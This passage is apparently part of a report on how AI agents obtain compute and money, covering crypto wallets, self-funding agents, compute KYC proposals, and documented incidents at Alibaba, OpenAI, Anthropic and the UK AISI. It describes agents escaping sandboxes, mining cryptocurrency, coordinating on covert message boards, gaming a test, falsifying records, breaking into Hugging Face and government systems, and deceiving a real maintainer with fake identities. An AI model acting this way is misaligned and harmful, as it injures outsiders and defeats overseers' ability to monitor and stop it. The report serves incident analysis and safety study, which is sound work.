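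It also helps to know who owns an account. The hosting company Render stresses that an account opened through Stripe belongs to the developer, not Stripe. If an agent uses the account to attack someone, the provider can close it and contact the customer. *Cloudflare's new plan for AI agents* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wants agents to have "a face" online.

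The argument is weaker when a person could instead open each account and give the agent a narrow credential for it. That is slower, but the person sees each provider and price before the agent can spend anything. Stripe's tool also saves credentials in a plain-text file on the user's computer. Anthropic is more cautious and keeps credentials out of the agent's sandbox.

The convenience is probably worth the loss of control for an ordinary website, but it would be better for a person to approve each new provider if the agent can also obtain a model's weights. In May 2026, AWS, Azure and Google Cloud still required that a person open the account, according to InfoQ.

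### Paying from a cryptocurrency wallet

An agent can also pay from a cryptocurrency wallet, without a bank or card company. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that whoever holds the wallet's secret key can spend the money, and that the wallet doesn't need a verified owner. This suits agents, which can't open a bank account because they have no legal identity. Qu and colleagues point to a growing number of companies that accept cryptocurrency for access to AI models and for cloud servers.

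Many of these payments use a system called x402. When an agent requests a service, the seller replies with a price. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount, and an intermediary records the transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger. The payments are usually in USDC, a stablecoin worth one dollar. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system is appealing for very small purchases because a fixed card fee of 30 cents would use up almost all of a 31-cent payment.

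A wallet differs from the Cloudflare and Stripe service mainly in who can intervene. The user can lower the limit on a Stripe account, and Stripe can stop the payments. A wallet's balance may be its only limit, and the seller may have no customer to contact if something goes wrong.

The person who set up the agent can lose control of the money as well. Some agents run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), an agent can create its wallet's key there so that nobody else ever has it. The person who set up the agent then can't take the money back.

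But an agent with money still needs a computer to run on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet lets an agent make purchases automatically but does not make it independent, because people can still shut down the servers or the model it relies on. A sealed environment keeps the machine's owner from reading the key, but not from switching off the machine. Qu and colleagues also accept that an agent that covers its own costs depends on its host. They argue that it would have to start new copies faster than people could remove them to escape that dependence.

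### What self-funding agents have shown

The best-known project of this kind is Sigil Wen's Automaton. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* quotes the post in which Wen announced it as the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied, "Bro, this is wrong."

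According to Conway Research's own project description, *Automaton*, an agent creates a wallet when it first starts and uses it to get access to Conway Cloud, which sells servers and access to AI models without requiring a person to open an account. The agent switches to cheaper models as its balance falls and stops when the balance reaches zero. An agent with enough money can rent another sandbox, put funds in a new wallet and start a "child" there.

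The description explains how an agent can spend money and start other agents, but gives no figures for what any agent has earned. A person gives each agent its first instruction and can add money later. Wen reported buying more servers for Conway Cloud, so the agents depend on a company that can disconnect them.

The children are also copies in a limited sense, because most of the models Conway lists are closed, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A child built on one of them has no weights of its own and still depends on the model's developer.

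Other projects have shown that agents can pay for compute when someone else supplies the money. In Autonomys' *An AI Agent That Manages Its Own Compute and Remembers Itself*, the agent tops up its compute from a wallet that holds users' contributions. Agents on Spore.fun, launched in 2024, raise money by issuing their own cryptocurrency tokens and can create successors. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* reports that some of these agents survived and others died out under market pressure. But buyers of a new token may be speculating on its price, so these sales don't show that an agent can support itself through useful work. Qu and colleagues consider such agents fragile because most depend on token sales as their only source of income.

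To support itself, an agent has to meet the condition that Qu and colleagues set out:

expected income ≥ model calls + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

In August 2026, a developer in Poland gave an agent a server and a wallet containing $21.50 in USDC to test whether it could pay for itself. *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, the developer's application on Manifund for funding to continue the work, reports that the agent earned $1.11 in a month, bringing the wallet to $22.61. The server cost an estimated $10 a day, or about $300 over 30 days, which is about 270 times what the agent earned. (The developer puts the gap at about 125 times, which would fit roughly two weeks of costs.) Even a server at $5 a month would have cost more than four times the agent's income.

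The agent submitted work for 50 bounties (tasks with a posted reward) and had none rejected. It came first twice, once against 128 people, but it never sold anything directly to a customer. These results come from only one agent, and the developer acknowledges that a better one might have earned more.

Agents in general have become much better at paid work. Qu and colleagues cited a success rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. But the index supplies the projects, so it doesn't measure whether an agent can find customers or cover its costs.

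The market for agents selling to other agents is very small so far. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments in 30 days on Base, one of the main blockchains for them. The payments totalled $639,049, or about 5 cents each, and the 84,314 sellers received less than $8 each on average. At the prices in Palisade's paper, that total would have been enough to rent only about 220 to 350 data-centre processors for the month.

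Even these figures probably overstate real trade. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced $44.1 million of x402 payments on Base over 280 days. More than half of the value came from wallets paying themselves or from loops that returned the money to the same group. The researchers could confirm that only about $188,000 reached sellers they could name. Independent trade could be as high as $20.3 million, because they couldn't identify every recipient.

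Agents can hold money and buy compute with it, but there is still little evidence that they can earn enough from honest work to keep running. An agent does not need those earnings if a person funds it, or if it steals or commits fraud. The weak market for agents' honest work is therefore reassuring mainly about agents that nobody funds and that obey the law.

### Identity checks for renting compute

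Governments could require cloud companies to find out who their customers are, as banks already do. On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American companies renting out computing infrastructure be required to run programmes to identify foreign customers. Their foreign resellers would have to do the same, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. The department could also restrict access for foreign users involved in malicious hacking.

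The rule appears not to have taken effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted, but relies on a copy from March 2025. American export guidance issued in May 2025 can also affect cloud companies. Kharon says they may need a licence if they know that a Chinese company's AI work on their machines is linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This is much narrower than a general duty to identify customers.

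Researchers have proposed broader schemes, mostly aimed at the large amounts of compute used to train leading models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends that cloud companies identify customers who use significant amounts, report risky ones and refuse some of them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also have companies log each customer's usage and let regulators inspect the logs. It would bar them from providing more than a set amount of compute to anyone whose identity they hadn't verified.

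Privacy and cost are the main reasons for setting that amount high. The 2023 proposal warns that covering all AI use would mean collecting too much information to be useful and placing a heavy burden on industry. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) similarly favors thorough checks on a few large companies over checks on everyone.

Agents of the kind that Palisade tested need only one or two processors, while companies train leading models on many thousands. A threshold low enough to catch most of these agents would also cover many small businesses and students.

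Evasion is a problem at any threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that customers could split their work among several providers and that AI could help produce convincing fake documents. The models in AISI's 2025 tests still failed to produce such documents. An agent could also rent from a company in a country without such a rule, or copy itself to hardware that isn't rented. Qu and colleagues conclude that central controls would make self-funding agents rarer but would not prevent them altogether.

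One suggestion is that providers watch for unusual patterns of automated purchases and ask for human confirmation at sensitive points. This could work better than identity checks for small accounts, because a provider can notice an agent starting dozens of servers without knowing its owner's name. It would also catch some cases where a person passes the identity check and then hands the account to an agent.

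## Computing taken without permission by agents at Alibaba and OpenAI

Identity checks and spending limits apply only to agents that rent their machines. During training and testing, agents at Alibaba and OpenAI used computing power without permission, and nobody had told them to. The Alibaba agent misused its developer's own servers, while OpenAI's agents also ran code on other organisations' machines.

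### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME, a model meant to work as an agent on programming tasks. Its training included reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process makes behavior that scored well more likely. The agent ran its code in sandboxes on cloud servers.

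Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and others looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing large amounts of calculation. The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs, so they compared the alert times with records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent used its tools and ran code.

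In one episode, the agent opened a connection from a cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone at that address into the machine despite the firewall. The agent also used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of the task instructions or necessary for the tasks.

The researchers call these behaviours "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. An instrumental action is a means to some other goal, such as earning money to buy something. The term plausibly describes the network probing, since an agent might look on other machines for a file it needs. It fits the mining less well, because it's hard to see how cryptocurrency would help an agent finish a programming task.

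The account takes up a few paragraphs of a long technical paper and omits most of what an outsider would need to judge it. *Let It Flow* gives no dates, number of episodes, amount of compute or money, or transcripts. It also doesn't identify who controlled the outside address or who would have received the coins. Without transcripts, it's hard to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as the agent running software from one of its tasks that had a mining program hidden inside. The researchers do report that the agent itself started the steps that led to the traffic, which is some evidence against that explanation.

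Ordinary network security raised the first alarm, and the team's training measurements had given no warning. Detection was easier because the agent was on servers whose traffic the company already monitored. If the agent had moved its mining to somebody else's server, the researchers would have found it much harder to connect the traffic to a training run.

### Warning signs in May and June 2026

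The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is much better documented. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August 2026, and outside researchers investigated part of the incident.

OpenAI trained and tested the agents in sandboxes. Many had no direct internet access, but they could download software through a shared package service inside OpenAI's research environment. That service could fetch files from outside, which made it a possible route to the internet.

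On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the documents through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. Agents in separate runs found such notes and started leaving their own, and the service gradually became a message board. OpenAI had given all the agents the same credential, so they could use the service this way without breaking into anything.

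By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the package service. Other agents, which OpenAI had given limited web access, found publicly exposed credentials belonging to six Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face's systems. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. OpenAI has no evidence that the use of these accounts was connected to the break-in that Hugging Face later disclosed, which happened more than six weeks afterward.

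On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package service during ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can attack software through a specified weakness. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the test didn't need to stop.

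### The partial response of 5 July

The agents used the package service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the outage led to the internal investigation that revealed the agents had compromised the service. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of administrator control. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day they had rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

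The repairs addressed the damaged service but did little about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or how much it mattered, although the staff who handled the June alert had seen it. The agents were also taking a test that rewarded them for breaking into software, so blocking the known weaknesses was unlikely to stop them for long.

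### From outside access to 41 workers

On 8 July, agents again reached the public internet through the package service, this time using a previously unknown weakness. That afternoon, they started a new message board.

The next morning, agents began running code in a container that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Modal's own systems were not compromised. The agents used the container to run programs and send requests to other services. They also took over an account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, and stored files and credentials there. OpenAI had said in July that its models had broken into four accounts on four outside services in total.

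On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. On the morning of 11 July, agents got one of Hugging Face's production servers to disclose internal data, and by that afternoon they were running their own commands on it. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling a single worker (a process that handles datasets for Hugging Face's users) to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

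The agents ran code on 41 production workers altogether. They also downloaded four private code repositories, copied some private data, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging system.

Much of this was trial and error. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Forlini. A Hugging Face employee noticed that whenever an agent made a potentially destructive request to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This suggests the agents weren't trying to cause damage, though the theft of private code and credentials was harmful regardless of intent.

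OpenAI didn't stop the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time, and the outside investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) concludes that OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face's announcement.

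On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's own systems. Agents in a later round of tests were taking control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, where they read 956 stored secrets. The alert came 11 days after agents regained access to the internet and six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files agents had stored on the outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials while dealing with its own intruder, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and told the public on 21 July. By then, its responders had removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

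### The safeguards that failed

Several protections failed before Hugging Face was affected, and most of the failures were familiar ones in computer security.

| Protection | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Agents in the sandboxes could use a shared service that had outbound access |
| Separation between agents | Many runs shared one credential and one service, which let agents leave messages for each other |
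| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | OpenAI had a system for this but hadn't switched it on for these runs |
| Escalation of alerts | Staff saw warning signs in May and June, but the tests went on |

The shared credential was probably the least important of these. OpenAI removed it from new runs after the outage, but agents had another message board within three days. They could communicate as long as they all used one service that recorded their activity where others could see it.

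OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, knowing what to look for, and an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The June responders had already connected the suspicious activity to the right test and let it continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules on monitoring and on who may stop a test.

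### What the independent investigators found

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the agents' messages and reasoning. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents communicated through the main message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

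Roughly 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working in groups. The other 5% used OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol with some of its usual safeguards turned off.

Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by attacking a program through one specified weakness. Within hours of starting the message board, agents worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second check on how they had obtained the flag, which OpenAI hadn't implemented. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flags, so they didn't need to attack Hugging Face even to cheat.

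Instead, they spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scoring worked. OpenAI's explanation is simpler: the agents were looking for solutions online. Both may be true of different agents or different days, and in either case the agents were apparently trying to pass a test.

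Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other task to come up:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Some of this difference may come from time spent working, since agents with unsolvable tasks had more reason to keep going. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board.

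More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours took part in the attack once it was under way. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task, but went along with it because they expected the results to be useful to everyone on the board and because they generally tended to help other agents.

OpenAI's training had probably strengthened these habits. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use didn't work. OpenAI also found that, in rare cases, agents had learned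 to improvise ways of communicating when it hadn't given them one. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also used improvised message boards in reported incidents.

### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They didn't examine the warning signs in May, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems or the quality of its safeguards. They also didn't study how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

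OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

The investigators needed AI models to help read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading, even though it was one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators caught these agents making mistakes and describing malicious behaviour too charitably, and couldn't rule out deliberate deception. The investigators had no access to the main model because OpenAI had shut it down.

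These problems affect the findings about motive more than the timeline, which Hugging Face's own records support. The number of messages is also fairly reliable. But the claim that most agents wanted to learn about the scoring depends on an interpretation of their reasoning. AI agents did most of this interpretation, and people checked selected passages.

Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had falsified while testing ways to disguise their actions. All the cases they found were small and obvious. OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. The discrepancy matters because monitoring is much less useful if an agent can edit what the monitor reads.

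### Whether any weights left OpenAI

No public evidence shows that the agents took model weights out of OpenAI, or that a copy of either model ran anywhere else. OpenAI lists many things that the agents read or copied, and weights aren't among them, but it doesn't state outright that no weights left the company.

By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the weights of every model in the research model's family, and later moved them to restricted storage. In August, it announced tighter control of access to weights. A careful company would do both after an incident like this, so neither step is evidence that OpenAI had lost anything.

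The incident makes a developer's own security look like a weaker barrier to a closed model copying itself. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI had administrator control of part of its research infrastructure and could read hundreds of secrets. OpenAI hasn't said whether any of them would have helped the agents reach the weights.

### Why the agents wanted outside machines

The agents obtained outside compute without paying for it, which is one of the things a replicating system would have to do. They don't seem to have tried to install themselves on the outside machines, which they used for more ordinary purposes. The Modal customer's container gave them a more flexible internet connection than the package service did, and the storage account gave them somewhere to keep files. Hugging Face's servers held information they thought would help with the test.

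The OpenAI agents mostly gained a better position on the network from these machines. They had no obvious need for more processing power, since OpenAI was already running their models, and Hugging Face's dataset workers would probably have been poor hosts for a large model. The Alibaba agent is different because the only purpose of mining is to turn processing power into money.

The agents' behaviour also gives little sign that they wanted to survive. Some ran experiments that could ruin or end their own runs to get information for the others. Long-running agents recruited volunteers for these experiments from agents with little budget left, sometimes pressuring them heavily. An agent that valued its own continuation would presumably have refused to take part.

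The agents' work, however, outlasted individual agents. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newer agent went on to direct hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Because ending a run did not remove the access it had gained, OpenAI would have had to clean up the shared systems as well as stop the agents.

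The strongest evidence here about replication concerns the agents' ability to do it. In the Palisade experiments, the researchers had prepared the targets and made them easy to enter, and critics reasonably objected to this. Hugging Face was a real company with its own security staff, and nobody had arranged for the agents to succeed. The agents did have a lot of help, including publicly exposed credentials, hundreds of other agents and OpenAI's computing budget. They also depended on OpenAI throughout. When the coordinating agents' runs ended on 12 July, the programs they had left on Hugging Face's machines could fetch instructions but couldn't plan anything themselves.

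An open-weight model with the same skills wouldn't depend on a developer in this way, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as the models in this incident.

The agents did not aim to copy themselves, but this is only moderately reassuring. They broke into a company to pass a test they could have passed by submitting an answer they already had. Neither report identifies anything in their training that would clearly have stopped them from trying to copy themselves if that had looked useful for the same purpose.

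### How much the production safeguards would have helped

OpenAI stresses that these agents lacked the protections it gives customers' agents. It normally blocks dangerous hacking requests before they reach the model. Its products also give agents standing instructions to stay within bounds, and it offers customers a mode in which a second model reviews risky actions. OpenAI turns some of these protections off in hacking tests to learn what the model can do without them.

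After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents attacked infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the agents use the harness and standing instructions from its products. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't publish the number of runs or the original rate. It attributes the result to ChatGPT's harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

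Even if the figure is right, a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk when there are many agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Suppose that there were 20,000, of which 700 joined the attack, or 3.5%. Dividing that rate by 100 gives 0.035%, or seven agents. If the agents acted independently, the chance that at least one would still attack would be:

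1 − (1 − 0.00035)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%

The agents influenced one another, which could change the result in either direction. Most joined after seeing others on the message board, so seven scattered agents might never have organised anything. But a single agent that found a way out could have shared it with thousands of others.

The larger difficulty is that developers deliberately test models without these protections and will keep doing so. The behaviour first appeared in training runs, which didn't use them either. OpenAI's result is good evidence that a customer's agent is much less likely to do this, but it doesn't make the internal tests any safer. For those, OpenAI needs a sandbox that can contain a model with no safeguards.

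Blocking hacking requests can also hinder defenders. Forlini reports that Anthropic's models refused a large part of the work when Hugging Face tried to use them against the attack. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai.

### The Australian government systems

In September 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government website in June and that officials were checking whether other systems had been breached, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) describes the incident as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

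OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

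The agent got the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials, or of any lasting access to the server.

The direct harm was therefore much smaller than at Hugging Face, but this case is more worrying in one way. The July agents were taking a test that rewarded hacking and contained impossible tasks, which largely explains their attack. Here, an agent with an ordinary research task broke into a server after it couldn't get the data it was looking for. Like the July agents, it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards, so the case is weak evidence about the agents that OpenAI's customers use.

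OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of past training and test runs. It notified Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI sent the notice to an email address for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

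OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access, which it said involved more than one government website, and for its handling of the response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology before a parliamentary committee in October, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the government's case for the legislation.

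## Agents with internet access in tests by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's agents had to break through a shared service before they could attack Hugging Face. Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents in their hacking tests had acted against outsiders using internet access they already had. Anthropic had left this access open by mistake, while AISI had provided it deliberately. Neither had given the agents rules about what they could do online.

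### Anthropic's unnoticed connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own past tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff started the check on 23 July, stopped all the company's hacking tests that day, and had found three incidents among 141,006 runs by the next day.

All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which, like ExploitGym, ask an agent to retrieve a hidden piece of data. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic told the agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected, and neither company knew. The agents' instructions set no limits on where they could look for the data.

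In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, then found a real company with the same name online. It broke in, took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model eventually wrote in all four runs that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In September, Anthropic added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which makes the incident more serious than the July account suggested.

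Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems, whose owners had nothing to do with the test, in about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure.

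The incident also gives some evidence about whether agents can obtain resources. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish the package, and the sign-up checks led it to look for a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for one and failed, but eventually found a free way around the requirement. The checks delayed the agent but did not stop it, and they were real, whereas AISI had to simulate such checks in RepliBench.

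In the last of the three incidents, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the system as unrelated to the exercise. In July, Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging because the model was its most recent. But when researchers later reran the model from different points in the same episode, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

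Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, which is to investigate all four incidents. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter picked out. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. That is fairly reassuring, but a reviewer built on Claude could be misled by the same reasoning that misled the agents.

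### AISI's deliberate access

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which AISI was comparing an existing cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with a new one. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems, but the agents could use the open internet, as was then standard in AISI's hacking tests. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, as OpenAI had done in its own tests.

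In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The 10 runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. The five other models had no such runs, but this is weak evidence that they are safer. Even if the true rate were 6% for each of them, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no such run in 44.

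AISI's 8% is also not comparable with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, because all of AISI's agents had an open route to the internet. Anthropic's total includes every run in which it thought a model could have obtained internet access, and many of those runs probably had no open route.

### What the agents did to outsiders

In the most serious run, the agent mistook a public software project for part of its task and tried to insert malicious code into it. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. It also sent messages and files to real people. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the UK AI Security Institute called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using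 sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used them. As at OpenAI, stopping one run did not undo what it had set up for the next, but here some of that material was on GitHub, a public website AISI didn't control. AISI had to work with the company to remove it and notify the affected users.

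AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced by Willison (2026). AISI wrote that in several cases harm was avoided only narrowly and because people were alert, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

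### The delay in noticing

The unsanctioned activity ran from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began checking the agent's records within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

By then the activity had been going on for between 54 and 84 hours, depending on when it began on 25 July and how early in the morning the alert came. AISI took an hour to respond, which was less than 2% of the total. Stopping every agent the moment the alert arrived would have ended the activity only an hour sooner, while detecting it in half the time would have ended it more than a day sooner.

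AISI had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch this test as it ran. Willison's diagram includes a 34.5-hour timeline of the most serious run. During that run, someone outside AISI warned publicly that the code contained malware, and the agent denied it from two different accounts. This person may therefore have noticed the attack before AISI did.

Anthropic took much longer to find its incidents. The earliest of those it disclosed in July took three to four months to find, and the one from January took about seven. No alarm had gone off in either case, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either.

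Stopping an agent within an hour is too slow to prevent some kinds of harm. Mythos 5's package had run on 15 systems by the time PyPI removed it. If someone at Anthropic had noticed the upload immediately and responded as quickly as AISI did, the package could still have reached most of them. Only blocking the upload would have reliably protected those systems.

### Whether the agents had permission

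One defence of the agents is that they had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet", as AISI's technical report put it, according to the legal news service Out-Law. AISI accepts that this contributed to the incident. Agents in a hacking test are also told to attack something, so they can't simply treat all attacks as off limits. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters had attacked real targets.

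AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools for the task. That permission did not extend to acting against people unconnected with the test.

AISI couldn't have given that permission anyway, because it didn't own the project, so the missing rules don't excuse what happened to the maintainer. They do matter for judging how much the test's designers are at fault and whether clearer instructions would have prevented it.

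Anthropic's agents had a better excuse than AISI's, because Anthropic had incorrectly told them they had no internet access. An agent told this can infer that everything it reaches must be simulated. In July, Anthropic in effect called this inference "arguably reasonable" and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September. When its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident separately, without the preceding history, the copies were much more likely than the original agent to recognise a real system. The original agent had also noted several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets making strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely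 on what Claude said it believed".

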